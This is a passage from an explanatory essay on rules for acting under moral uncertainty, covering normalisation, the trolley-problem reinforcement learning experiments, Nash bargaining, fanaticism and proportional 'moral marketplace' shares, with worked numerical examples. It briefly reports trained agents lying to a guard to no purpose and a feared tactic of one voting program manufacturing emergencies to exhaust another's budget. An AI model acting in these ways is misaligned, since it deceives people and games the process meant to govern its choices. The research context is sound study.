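| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Rat research | −50 | 0 | – | 0 |

Abdullah funds disease eradication if the rat research is not among his options but cash transfers if it is, although he would never consider funding the research and has learned nothing about the other three options. The research's score of −50 stretches the range of the all-species view from 10 to 70, so disease eradication's 5-point lead over cash transfers on that view counts for a seventh of what it did before. Variance normalisation reverses the choice in the same way.

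As a remedy, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only among *undominated* options. An option is dominated if some other option is at least as good under every hypothesis and better under at least one. For example, cash transfers beat the rat research under both hypotheses. If Abdullah leaves the rat research out when he sets the scales, it doesn't affect how the other options compare.

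He could also fix the scales permanently by measuring spread over every possible option, available or not. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think his choice shouldn't depend on whether that larger set contains dominated options either.

### Are the stakes gone too?

Baker accepts that normalisation prevents fanaticism, but objects that it does so by making the agent insensitive to stakes altogether. Suppose an agent has equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the very poor and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion, inspired by the film *The Big Lebowski*, that mainly teaches people to take it easy. Intuitively, the agent should put far more time and money into helping the poor than into leisure such as bowling, because much more is at stake if Singer is right. Normalisation instead gives the two views equal weight in the agent's decisions.

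Rescaling gives an equally awkward result for an agent with 49% credence that some animals have moral standing. If its only options are to harm them massively or leave them alone, rescaling makes the gap in value between the options the same under both hypotheses, so the agent follows the more probable one and harms the animals.

One possible answer is to normalise only theories that can't be compared, as MacAskill and colleagues do. If we can tell that Singer's view has higher stakes than Dudeism, we should use that comparison instead of erasing it. But this removes the protection against fanaticism in cases where the agent needs it. The 100-unit example assumes a common scale, and an agent that uses that scale gives everything to C.

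A better answer uses Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's distinction between two meanings of "high stakes". A choice can matter more under one theory than under another, or it can matter more than most other choices under the same theory. Only the first comparison requires a common scale. An agent can preserve stakes in the second sense by setting each hypothesis's scale once, using many decisions, instead of resetting it for each decision.

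Suppose the agent faces ten decisions, each between two options. On Singer's view, the gap in value between the options is 100 in one decision and 1 in the other nine. On Dudeism, the gap is always 1. The agent divides each theory's gaps by their typical size, measured as the square root of the average squared gap. This typical size is about 31.6 for Singer's view and 1 for Dudeism. After rescaling, Singer's view counts for 3.16 in the big decision and 0.03 in each of the others, while Dudeism counts for 1 in every decision. So the agent follows Singer's view when doing so matters most and Dudeism the rest of the time.

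Setting the scale this way also limits C's influence. Suppose C's stakes all fall in one decision, while A's are the same in every decision. If the agent gives C 0.1% credence and A 60%, C can outweigh A in that one decision only if the agent sets the scales over more than 360,000 decisions, however large C's stakes are.

Baker's objection still applies in one kind of case, where the stakes are high in every decision according to one theory. If Singer's view had a gap of 100 in all ten decisions, rescaling would reduce each gap to 1, and the two theories would tie each time. A defender of normalisation has to say that a theory on which every decision is momentous deserves no more weight than one on which none is. That is hard to accept if we can compare the two theories, although this equal treatment is what makes fanatical theories harmless.

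### Simulated trolley problems

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) put two rules of this general kind into artificial agents. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Ecoffet and Lehman replaced the usual single reward function with one for utilitarianism and one for deontology, and gave the agent a fixed credence in each. They wanted the theories to have *proportional say*, meaning that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the scale of its rewards.

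The agents move around small grids that represent versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to hit X people. In the classic version, the agent can stand on a switch to divert the trolley onto a track with one person. In the double version, there are two people on the other track, and the agent can also stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it. A third version is the classic one with an added "doomsday" action that harms a great many people.

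| Outcome | Versions | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley hits X people | All | −X | 0 |
| Trolley hits one person on the other track | Classic, doomsday | −1 | −1 |
| Trolley hits two people on the other track | Double | −2 | −1 |
| Agent pushes the large man | Double | −1 | −4 |
| Doomsday | Doomsday | −300 | −10 |

Ecoffet and Lehman drew X at random between 1 and 10 in each training episode and trained the agents under many credences. They then mapped what each agent did at 300 credence levels and 300 values of X.

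One test shows the problem with simply weighting rewards by credence. Changing the deontological score for diverting the trolley from −1 to −10 leaves the theory itself unchanged, because it has no fixed units. After this change, an agent that maximised expected choiceworthiness behaved quite differently, while an agent that used variance normalisation behaved the same.

### Nash voting

Under *Nash voting*, which is a different rule from Nash bargaining, a separate learning program acts for each theory. At every step, each program casts a vote of any size for or against each available action. The agent weights each vote by the credence in that program's theory, adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total. Both programs start with the same budget for votes, which has to last the whole episode. Each learns to use its budget to get the best results by its own theory, given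 how the other votes. The rule is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which neither program could do better by changing its strategy alone.

Multiplying the votes by credence can lead to a different decision than giving likelier theories bigger budgets. Suppose a vote costs the square of its size, and the agent has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology. With budgets of 0.6 and 0.4, the largest possible votes are about 0.77 and 0.63, so the agent diverts the trolley. But if deontology has two variants with 20% credence each, and they agree about trolleys, each can cast a vote of about 0.45. Their votes total 0.89, so the agent does nothing. Multiplying the votes by credence avoids this version of the counting problem.

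The experiments revealed two flaws in Nash voting. First, it can be insensitive to stakes. In the classic problem, the theory with more credence always determined the choice, whether the trolley threatened two people or ten. Since there was only one decision, both programs used all their votes on it, and the number of votes they had didn't depend on X. When each episode contained two trolley problems and X was unknown for the later one, the programs sometimes saved votes for the later problem, which made the agent's earlier choice somewhat sensitive to X.

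Nash voting can also fail to find a compromise. In the double problem, utilitarianism favours pushing the large man and deontology favours doing nothing. Diverting the trolley towards two people is a fairly good option on both theories if X is large, but apart from minor glitches, the agent never chose this option. Instead, whichever program had even slightly more credence secured the action its theory favoured.

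Part of the trouble is that each program is trained against a known opponent. Ecoffet and Lehman ran another version in which a program had no information during training about which theory it faced. The possibilities included an artificial "altered deontology" that mildly opposes pushing the man and strongly opposes diverting the trolley. With less opportunity for tactics, the agent sometimes compromised. Ecoffet and Lehman also worry that a program might learn to create emergencies for the other theory to exhaust its budget, but they didn't test this.

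### Variance voting

The other rule, *variance voting*, removes the tactics by making the votes reflect each theory's actual preferences. A theory's vote for an action has to be its score for that action, apart from a change of scale and zero point. Ecoffet and Lehman show that this leads to variance normalisation in three steps:

1. Give every theory the same budget, and let a vote cost the square of its size.
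2. Moving the zero point adds the same amount to every action, so it can't affect the outcome. The cheapest zero point is the theory's average score.
3. To have as much influence as possible, a theory should use the largest scale it can afford. Its total cost is proportional to the variance of its scores, so the scale that uses up the budget is the one that divides by the standard deviation.

The proof assumes that the theories' votes don't affect which situations the agent encounters. It also depends on the squared cost. If a vote cost its absolute size, the same reasoning would lead us to equalise the average distance from the median instead of the variance. So the proof is a good argument for equalising variance only if we already have a reason to prefer squared costs.

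Ecoffet and Lehman average each theory's variance over all the situations the agent encounters. This is the long-run scale that helps against Baker's objection. In the experiments, the agent became more willing to divert the trolley as X rose, even with only one decision per episode.

We can roughly estimate the effect by treating each episode as a single choice, with every value of X from 1 to 10 equally likely. An agent with equal credence in the two theories diverts the trolley when X is above about 6.2. With 90% credence in utilitarianism, the threshold is about 1.6. With 40%, it is about 8.8, which X exceeds in roughly 13% of episodes. In a long series of indivisible choices, a substantial minority hypothesis therefore determines the choice when the stakes are highest according to that hypothesis. This partly meets the preservation demand. However, if utilitarianism has less than about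 37% credence, it never determines the choice in this range of X.

Under variance voting, the trained agent also chose the compromise in the double problem. It diverted the trolley when the two credences were fairly close, and did so more often as X rose. By the same rough calculation, an agent with equal credences diverts the trolley when X is above about 3.3, and an agent pushes the large man only if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 80%.

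Another experiment revealed a problem that arises only when decisions come in a sequence. In this version, a guard protects the large man, so the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push him. Lying without pushing is pointless on both theories, but agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method, often did it. Q-learning estimated the value of lying for utilitarianism as if utilitarianism would also control the next move, but deontology often outvoted it there. Ecoffet and Lehman largely solved this by estimating each action's value from what the agent would actually do next.

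### The doomsday option

Variance voting has the same weakness as Abdullah's range normalisation. When doomsday was available, the agent did nothing in many cases where it would otherwise have diverted the trolley, even though both theories rank doomsday worst and the agent never chose it. Doomsday scores −300 under utilitarianism and only −10 under deontology, so it increases the variance much more under utilitarianism, and rescaling then shrinks the utilitarian difference between one victim and X victims. In the simplified calculation, the credence in utilitarianism needed to save ten people rises from about 37% to about 78%. Nash voting was immune because its programs didn't need to waste votes on an option neither theory favoured.

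Leaving out dominated options when measuring the variance would solve this case. However, Ecoffet and Lehman point out that this fails if the agent gives even a small credence to a third theory that favours doomsday, because the option is then no longer dominated.

Suppose Abdullah gives 0.1% credence to a view on which only the rat research has any value, and splits the rest equally between the other two views. The rat research is now undominated, so it stretches the all-species scale again, and he switches from disease eradication to cash transfers, which now win by about 0.93 to 0.91. The new view's stakes play no role, so this isn't fanaticism in the usual sense. But it is strange that a hypothesis he finds about 500 times less likely than either alternative can change his choice between two options it ranks equally. He could ignore such hypotheses when deciding which options are dominated,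 but then he would need a credence cutoff, with all the problems that cutoffs have.

Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that no rule avoids every flaw of this kind. They cite a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about voting systems that don't involve chance. Arrow proved that if such a system never picks an option when every voter prefers another, and never changes its choice between two options because a third becomes available, it must always follow one particular voter. Variance voting meets the first condition but not the second. Ecoffet and Lehman think the reverse is true of Nash voting, but they offer no proof.

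These experiments are an early demonstration and can't show how a capable agent would behave in realistic situations. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once. Nash voting was often unstable, and when a run didn't settle, they published the map they judged most representative of the equilibrium. They also describe an artificial case in which their variance-voting method can never settle, because each time the agent picks one of two paths, it encounters situations that change the variances enough to make the other path look better.

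### Credences that depend on the situation

Ecoffet and Lehman kept the credences fixed within each episode. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that an agent should adjust them to the circumstances, and even to the action it is evaluating. They return to the firefighter robot, which is now in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. The left room contains scarce insulin that could keep dozens of patients alive, and the right room contains an unconscious patient who will die without help. The case for going left depends on the blockade lasting, which the robot has little time or computing power to predict.

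Szabo and Modgil therefore reduce the weight of utilitarianism for the left room only. Suppose the robot starts with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology, and rates the reliability of its utilitarian assessment of the left room at 0.1. Multiplying the credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 gives 0.06, against 0.4 for deontology, and these rescale to about 13% and 87%. For the right room, the credences remain 60% and 40%.

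This can make the robot act against every theory it takes seriously. In another version, the robot starts with 60% credence in act utilitarianism (judging each action by its consequences) and 40% in two-level utilitarianism (following rules where they exist and calculating consequences where they don't). All the calculations are unreliable, but the rule about saving lives in the right room is reliable.

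| Theory | Weight for left room | Score for left room | Weight for right room | Score for right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot goes right even though both theories favour the left room. Szabo and Modgil argue that this is a form of Simpson's paradox rather than a defect. In Simpson's paradox, a pattern that holds within separate groups reverses when the groups are combined. Their example is the University of California, Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate than men overall but a higher one in most of the largest departments, because women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

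The robot's choice in this comparison depends on an arbitrary zero point. If we subtract 3 from both scores under two-level utilitarianism, the theory stays the same, since only the differences between its scores matter, but the left room now wins by 1 to 0. It is also unclear why a poor forecast should reduce the weight of utilitarianism. A utilitarian would already account for the uncertainty by giving more probability to an early end to the blockade.

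Szabo and Modgil weight the scores without normalising them, so their proposal does not limit C's influence, and they leave fanaticism to future work. Adjusting credences could make fanaticism worse. They prove that their method can turn any set of nonzero credences into any other, given a suitable context. If the agent rated the reliability of its assessments under A and B at 0.0001 and that of its assessment under C at 1, C's weight would rise from 0.1% to about 91%, and C could then determine the choice even with ordinary stakes.

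## Bargaining between hypotheses

Rescaling cancels C's huge stakes, but B still gets nothing when the agent divides its 100 units. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examine a rule that restrains C and also gives B a share. They take it from bargaining theory, which studies how people with different aims reach agreements that benefit all of them. Imagine that each value hypothesis has a representative who cares only about how good things are according to that hypothesis. The agent then does whatever these representatives would agree on. (Bostrom and others had already suggested treating hypotheses like delegates in a parliament. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt keep the bargaining and set aside the voting.)

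### The Nash bargaining solution

The rule needs a *disagreement point*, d, which is what would happen if the representatives failed to agree. The *gain* from an option a under hypothesis h is how much better the option is than disagreement:

G(a, h) = CW(a, h) − CW(d, h)

The representatives consider only options under which no gain is negative, because anyone who would do better without an agreement can refuse to make one. Among these, the agent picks the option with the highest product

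G(a, h₁)^c(h₁) × G(a, h₂)^c(h₂) × … × G(a, hₙ)^c(hₙ)

in which the exponent of each gain is the agent's credence in that hypothesis. This is the *asymmetric Nash bargaining solution*. The options include lotteries, such as tossing a coin between two acts, and the gain from a lottery is its expected gain.

The mathematician John Nash worked out the original version, without exponents, in 1950. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list the four conditions that only Nash's solution satisfies:

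- Rescaling one party's numbers makes no difference.
- The parties never settle for an option if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.
- Parties with the same preferences and the same disagreement point do equally well.
- Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference.

With the exponents, the parties are no longer treated equally, since a hypothesis with 60% credence should count for more than one with 40%. The condition about removing options is also open to dispute. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention the objection that a negotiator may aim lower once the best achievable result is worse.

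Taking logarithms makes the rule easier to compare with the others. The logarithm of a number rises whenever the number does, so the option with the highest product is also the one with the highest value of

c(h₁) × log G(a, h₁) + c(h₂) × log G(a, h₂) + … + c(hₙ) × log G(a, hₙ)

This is the formula for expected choiceworthiness, with the logarithm of the gain in place of the choiceworthiness. The rule needs no common scale between hypotheses. If we multiply all of C's numbers by 1,000, we add 0.001 × log 1,000 to every option's total, so the ranking stays the same. If we add a constant to C's numbers, it cancels out when we subtract the value of d.

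In the main example, suppose the agent spends nothing if the hypotheses disagree. The gains from agreement are then a for A, b for B and 10,000c for C, where a, b and c are the units spent on each project. A tiny increase in spending raises the weighted sum of natural logarithms at a rate of 0.6/a per unit for A's project, 0.399/b for B's and 0.001/c for C's. The sum is largest when these rates are equal, which happens when A gets 60 units, B gets 39.9 and C gets 0.1. The 10,000 doesn't affect the rates, so C would still get 0.1 units if its stakes were a trillion times higher. This split meets both demands. Under the same rule, the paperclip agent would leave 40% of the universe for human flourishing.

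The rule also handles the counting problem well. If A is really two hypotheses that have 30% credence each and agree about every option, their gains are identical. Splitting A therefore doesn't change the result, because x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6.

### Lotteries and compromises

In the indivisible version, giving all 100 units to any one project produces no gain under the other two hypotheses, so the product is zero. Only a lottery gives all three representatives an expected gain, and the best one has a 60% chance of funding A, a 39.9% chance of funding B and a 0.1% chance of funding C.

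Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove a result of this kind for two hypotheses that disagree about two options. If failing to reach an agreement would be exactly as bad for each representative as losing the dispute, the solution is a lottery in which each option's chance equals the agent's credence in the hypothesis that favours it. The firefighter robot would go left with 99% probability and right with 1%, whatever deontology's scores for the two rooms. Some people will object to a robot choosing by lottery in a fire, and a 1% chance of following deontology is a chance of doing what the robot thinks is almost certainly wrong. But C's stakes don't affect how likely it is to win, and B has a real chance of winning.

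When there is a decent compromise, the agent often doesn't need a lottery. Here is Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example:

| Option | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis's favourite | 1 | 0 |
| Compromise | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Second hypothesis's favourite | 0 | 1 |

If disagreement is worth 0 to both hypotheses, the agent chooses the compromise for certain whenever its credence in the first hypothesis is between 0.3 and 0.7. At a credence of 0.8, it chooses a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the compromise and a one-third chance of the option that the first hypothesis ranks highest.

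If we take these numbers as a common scale, the expected choiceworthiness rule picks the compromise over exactly the same range, since the compromise scores 0.7 and the favourites score 0.3 to 0.7. So the bargaining rule doesn't favour compromise unusually strongly here. Outside the range, it moves gradually towards the more probable hypothesis instead of switching to it completely, as the expected choiceworthiness rule does.

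### What happens without an agreement?

Real negotiators can often find out what will happen if talks fail. There is no such fact about value hypotheses, because their bargaining is only a metaphor. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore treat the disagreement point as something a theorist has to choose, and they consider several candidates:

- the lowest score that any available option gets under each hypothesis, even if no single option is the worst under all of them
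- a lottery in which each hypothesis's favourite option has a probability equal to the agent's credence in it
- some outcome fixed in advance, such as the agent doing nothing.

Kaczmarek and colleagues have a different candidate, based on giving each representative a proportional share of the agent's resources.

In the main example, the three candidates on the list lead to the same expected shares. But if disagreement meant the agent would spend everything on A, A's representative could refuse every other allocation, and B would get nothing.

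The candidates also give different results in the case of Abdullah, who has equal credence in the all-species view and the humans-only view and has to choose a grant. The table shows what he should do under the Nash rule.

| Disagreement point | Value on all-species view | Value on humans-only view | Abdullah's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores, ignoring the rat research | 10 | 0 | Disease eradication |
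| Lowest scores, including the rat research | −50 | 0 | Cash transfers |
| Equal chance of each view's favourite | 15 | 5 | 78% chance of disease eradication, 22% chance of vegan leaflets |

Including the rat research reverses his choice, as it did under normalisation, but by a different mechanism. It makes disagreement so bad on the all-species view that that view's representative gains 60 from cash transfers and 65 from disease eradication, a proportionally small difference. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take this as a reason to measure the lowest scores only among undominated options, as they suggest for normalisation.

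That remedy has the same weakness Ecoffet and Lehman found in the doomsday case. If Abdullah gives 0.1% credence to the view that values only the rat research, the disagreement point falls to −50 again. He then chooses a lottery with a 99.9% chance of cash transfers and a 0.1% chance of injecting the rats.

Doing nothing is a poor disagreement point because it can let the representative of a very unlikely hypothesis block all spending. Suppose the agent with 100 units gives one-in-a-million credence to a hypothesis on which spending any of them is wrong. Its representative prefers disagreement to any spending, and since an agreement needs everyone's consent, the agent spends nothing. This happens even if the hypothesis doesn't involve high stakes. If the disagreement point instead gives each hypothesis its lowest available score, this representative gains from any amount left unspent, and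 the agent holds back only about 0.0001 of a unit.

### How fanaticism returns

Since multiplying a hypothesis's numbers by a constant doesn't change the result, Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that the Nash approach is not fanatical. The approach does prevent enormous stakes from causing fanaticism, as they usually do, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found that fanaticism can also arise through the disagreement point.

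Suppose the agent has 99% credence in a hypothesis H that favours option P and 1% credence in a hypothesis J that favours option Q. Only these two options and lotteries between them are available. The agent chooses Q outright if

c(J)/c(H) > [CW(P, H) − CW(Q, H)] / G(Q, H) × G(Q, J) / [CW(Q, J) − CW(P, J)]

The first fraction on the right compares what H's representative loses by giving in with what it would still gain over disagreement. The second compares what J's representative gains over disagreement with what it gains by winning the dispute.

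Suppose the dispute is worth 1 unit on each hypothesis's own scale, and disagreement is exactly as bad for J's representative as losing the dispute. The last fraction is then 1/1, and the condition becomes 1/99 > 1/G(Q, H). So J, with 1% credence, gets its way completely if disagreement would leave H's representative more than 99 units worse off than giving in would.

J's influence grows steadily before that point:

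| How much worse disagreement is than Q, according to H | Chance that the agent chooses Q |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 49 | 50% |
| 99 or more | 100% |

This happens because the rule uses the logarithm of each gain, which makes it respond to proportional changes. If disagreement is 99 units worse than Q for H's representative, getting P instead of Q raises H's gain from 99 to 100, or about 1%, but reduces J's gain from 1 to 0. The rule therefore gives much more weight to J losing its whole gain than to H missing a 1% increase.

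In the main example, suppose disagreement would be as bad for A's representative as losing 150 existing units of A's project, while B and C would get nothing. A's share then falls from 60 units to zero, even though A is the most likely hypothesis. B gets 99.75 units and C gets 0.25.

J takes over, but not because of its own stakes, so this may not violate the non-domination demand as defined at the start. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that H's representative is in a weak bargaining position, and that we should expect bargaining to produce results like this. But as they say, that won't comfort anyone who thought it wrong for a hypothesis with 1% credence to dictate the choice. It is even odder that H loses *because* it has so much at stake if the talks fail.

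It might seem safer to let disagreement be a lottery between the hypotheses' favourites, since H's favourite would win 99% of the time. But the remaining 1% can still be frightening. Suppose there is a third option, R:

| Option | H (credence 99%) | J (credence 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 |
| Q | −1 | 0.5 |
| R | −1,000,000 | 1 |

Disagreement now means a 1% chance of R, which lowers the expected score of disagreement under H to −10,000. H's representative will accept Q to avoid this, and J's representative will reject P because it is slightly worse for J than the lottery. The agent therefore chooses Q for certain, as it would if the disagreement point used the lowest undominated scores. In both cases, the agent chooses Q instead of P only because the option that scores highest under J, which the agent never picks, would be terrible if H is true.

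The logarithm keeps C from being ignored and from overriding the other hypotheses, but both effects depend on which disagreement point is chosen as the baseline. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether their condition for fanaticism holds in the real cases that worry people, such as Heiyau's concern for insects, because no choice of disagreement point is uniquely compelling. They describe the Nash approach as somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than the expected choiceworthiness rule, though not immune.

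### Splitting or gambling

One of their two main objections concerns James, who is inclined to divide his budget between reducing poverty and improving animal welfare. If returns are constant and disagreement gives each representative the lowest available score, following the Nash rule means splitting the money in proportion to his credences. The rule therefore seems to justify what many donors already want to do.

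But the bargaining solution ranks a gamble as highly as a split. Suppose James has 60% credence in the view that favours the poverty charity. According to each view, giving that charity 60% of the money has the same expected value as a 60% chance of giving it everything. Each view therefore gains the same amount under either option, so the product of the gains is also the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin for the whole budget.

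For the paperclip agent, the same rule makes dividing the universe 60–40 no better than a single draw with a 60% chance that the universe becomes nothing but paperclips. The draw gives flourishing a real chance, but it seems a poor way to meet the preservation demand. Even slightly diminishing returns would lead the agent to divide the universe instead, and if value grows with the square root of resources, the best shares would still be 60 and 40. Under the hypothesis that favours paperclips, a 60% share would then be worth about 77% as much as the whole universe, while a 60% chance of the whole would be worth 60%.

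The indifference arises because the rule first averages over factual uncertainty within each hypothesis and then takes logarithms. This makes it risk-averse about which hypothesis is true but risk-neutral about how things turn out. It can therefore treat an act that, under each hypothesis, will end in either triumph or catastrophe as just as safe as one that is certain to be moderately good.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the defence that, if splitting is desirable for society as a whole, thousands of donors each tossing a weighted coin will give the charities roughly proportional shares anyway. They reply that this uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem. The defence also doesn't help an agent that controls the whole universe and tosses the coin only once.

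Another response is to distrust the intuition. In *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, an online discussion of the draft, richard_ngo (2019) points out that people have strange intuitions about expected utility even when they are sure of their values. For example, they like to give to many charities even when one of them does the most good. If we can call that preference misguided, perhaps we can say the same of the objection to gambling. This challenge is fair, but it also threatens the bargaining rule, because the wish to split is one of the main reasons to find the rule attractive.

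Lotteries also bring the Nash rule into conflict with the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The rule can rank a coin toss between two equally supported options above both options, which an agent that maximises expected utility would never do. Suppose the agent draws lots for the 100 units and A wins. If the agent then applies the rule again, giving everything to A still has a product of zero, so the agent will want to draw again. This will repeat indefinitely unless the agent can bind itself to the first result.

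Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count the violation itself as an objection, because any rule that truly differs from maximising expected choiceworthiness must break one of the axioms. There is even some reason to expect such violations from cooperating agents. Dai (2008) argued in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* that two AIs that each follow standard decision theory may refuse to merge into a single AI that also follows it, but agree to merge into one that doesn't.

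### One decision or two

The other main objection is that the verdict can depend on whether the agent considers its decisions separately or together. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must choose between killing one person and letting two die. She also has $1 million to give away, either to support homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism and a common-sense view. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. The common-sense view strongly opposes killing and slightly favours helping the homeless.

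| Combination | Utilitarianism | Common-sense view |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats the two issues as a single decision, each representative gives way on the issue that matters less to them. With the lowest undominated scores as the disagreement point, she lets two die and spends the money on extinction risk, a combination worth 9 on both views. The rule is therefore sensitive to stakes in the sense that doesn't require a common scale, since each hypothesis determines the choice on the issue that matters more according to it.

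If she treats the decisions separately, there is nothing to trade. She tosses a coin for each, which gives her a one-in-four chance of each combination and an expected value of 0 on both views. She might kill someone and also pass up the chance to reduce extinction risk, which is terrible on both views. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. Planning her whole life at once would avoid it, but nobody can do that, and any narrower way of grouping decisions seems arbitrary. The expected choiceworthiness rule with a fixed scale doesn't have this problem as long as each theory adds up the values of the separate decisions.

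The same thing happens when decisions come one after another, as in the case that led Gustafsson to give up My Favourite Theory. There, the agent chooses between a safe option and a risky one after news has made one of two theories more likely. If the representatives bargain only after the news, with the lower of the two scores as each one's disagreement point, the agent takes the risky option with 60% probability. Before the news, this policy has an expected value of 3.64 on each theory, which is better than the 3.4 from following the more likely theory but worse than the 4 from always choosing the safe option. Representatives who bargained over the whole plan in advance would choose the safe option.

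Kaczmarek and colleagues think there is a principled way to group decisions, which they call *decisionism*. The options should be the plans a person is able to decide on at that moment, because a theory of this kind is for someone who is deciding what to do. Jenny can decide on any of the four combinations, so she should treat her two choices as one and let two die while reducing extinction risk. No human can decide on a complete plan for the rest of a long life, so decisionism doesn't require one.

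This gets Jenny's case right, and it is better than leaving the grouping to personal preference. But it makes the right act depend on how well the agent can plan. Two agents with the same credences and the same choices could be required to act differently because one can hold longer plans in mind. Kaczmarek and colleagues also leave open what counts as being able to decide on a plan, and describe themselves as cautiously optimistic. They add that normalisation has its own small-worlds problem.

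In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a version of the expected choiceworthiness rule that sets the scales by normalisation, because of the two objections about gambling and small worlds. They say the most plausible reason to resist this conclusion concerns fanaticism. They give the same verdict in the abstract of their working paper, but in the version published in 2024 they call it an open question which approach is better.

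### Deals about the size of the universe

Wei Dai pointed out in 2014 that bargaining over everything at once also has a strange consequence. Some hypotheses imply that value keeps growing with available resources, so far more is at stake in a vast universe than in a small one. On others, such as the view that mainly one's own comfort matters, the size of the universe makes little difference. Before anyone knows how large the universe is, representatives of these two kinds of hypothesis can both gain from a trade.

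Suppose the agent has 100 units to spend, with 40% credence in an unbounded hypothesis and 60% in a bounded one. It thinks the universe is equally likely to be small or vast. In a small universe, a unit is worth 1 on either hypothesis. In a vast one, it is worth a million on the unbounded hypothesis and still 1 on the bounded one. Without a deal, the agent gives 40 units to the unbounded hypothesis and 60 to the bounded one, whatever the size of the universe, and this split is the disagreement point.

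| | Units for unbounded hypothesis if small | Units for unbounded hypothesis if vast | Expected value on unbounded hypothesis | Expected value on bounded hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 40 | 40 | about 20 million | 60 |
| Nash solution | 0 | 56 | 28 million | 72 |

The unbounded hypothesis's representative gives up everything in the small universe for 16 extra units in the vast one, and both sides expect to do better.

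Now the agent learns that the universe is small. If it honours the deal, the unbounded hypothesis gets nothing, although the agent still has 40% credence in it. Dai suggested that people might be in this position. Physicists once thought the universe might support unlimited computation, and the evidence now points to a finite limit. If a person's hypotheses should have struck such a deal beforehand, perhaps they should now stop caring about the resources of our comparatively small universe, which could still support an astronomical number of lives. Dai's later post *Beyond Astronomical Waste* allows that a total utilitarian may reject this argument. In the 2019 discussion that richard_ngo started, Dai called the puzzle a central open problem for moral uncertainty in general.

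This is almost the reverse of Pascal's mugging. Because the unbounded hypothesis has enormous stakes, its representative trades away all its influence over the world the agent turns out to live in. In that world, the non-domination demand is met but the preservation demand is not.

The agent could refuse to be bound by bargains it never made. Or it could honour only the deals that the representatives would have struck earlier if they had known what the agent knows now. Once they know the size of the universe, they have nothing to trade, so the unbounded hypothesis keeps its 40 units. But an agent that follows this policy in both universes never benefits from the deal. Before it learns the size, the policy is worth 20 million instead of 28 million on one hypothesis and 60 instead of 72 on the other.

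The agent might change its mind about values as well as about physics. Suppose its credence in the unbounded hypothesis rises to 90% after it learns that the universe is small. Under the original deal, it would still spend all 100 units on a hypothesis it now thinks only 10% likely. To prevent this, the representatives would have to agree in advance how to redistribute the units after every possible change in the agent's credences, which is even harder than planning a whole life.

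## Shares and votes in proportion to credence

The Nash rule gives A, B and C shares equal to their credences only under some disagreement points. Kaczmarek and colleagues make the proportional division itself the disagreement point. In their *moral marketplace theory*, each value hypothesis has a representative who owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that hypothesis. The representatives can trade, and any who find no good deal spend their own share on the project they like best.

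When several deals are possible, the Nash bargaining solution determines which one is chosen. In this version, the exponents on the representatives' gains are all equal, because the credences have already determined how much each representative owns.

In the main example, no representative cares about the others' projects, so they have nothing to trade and the split is again 60, 39.9 and 0.1 units. The theory also answers one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's objections to bargaining. James, who wants to divide his budget between poverty and animal welfare, no longer has to regard a weighted coin toss for the whole budget as just as good as dividing it, because each representative already owns a share and would gain nothing from the toss.

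Some large donors already give roughly this way. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which divides its money among "worldviews" that combine moral and factual assumptions. But the theory simply assumes that 60% credence should mean owning 60% of the money. The case for the theory rests mostly on how well it handles examples.

### Three donors

A donor has 60% credence in a theory that favours deworming pills for children abroad and 40% in a theory that favours local soup kitchens. On each theory, a dollar does five times as much good at the favoured charity as at the other. If the donor gives d% of the money to deworming and the rest to soup kitchens, the gift is worth 100 + 4d on the deworming theory and 500 − 4d on the soup kitchen theory, where one unit is the good done by 1% of the money at the less favoured charity.

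| Share to deworming | Deworming theory | Soup kitchen theory | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 500 | 260 |
| 60% | 340 | 260 | 308 |
| 100% | 500 | 100 | 340 |

Each percentage point of the money moved to deworming adds 0.8 to the expected total, so the expected choiceworthiness rule assigns all the money to deworming, while the marketplace theory splits it 60–40.

The wish to split donations could be a bias. Investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, and they do the reverse when offered four stock funds and one bond fund. But this particular mistake doesn't affect the marketplace shares, which depend on the donor's credences and not on the number of charities listed.

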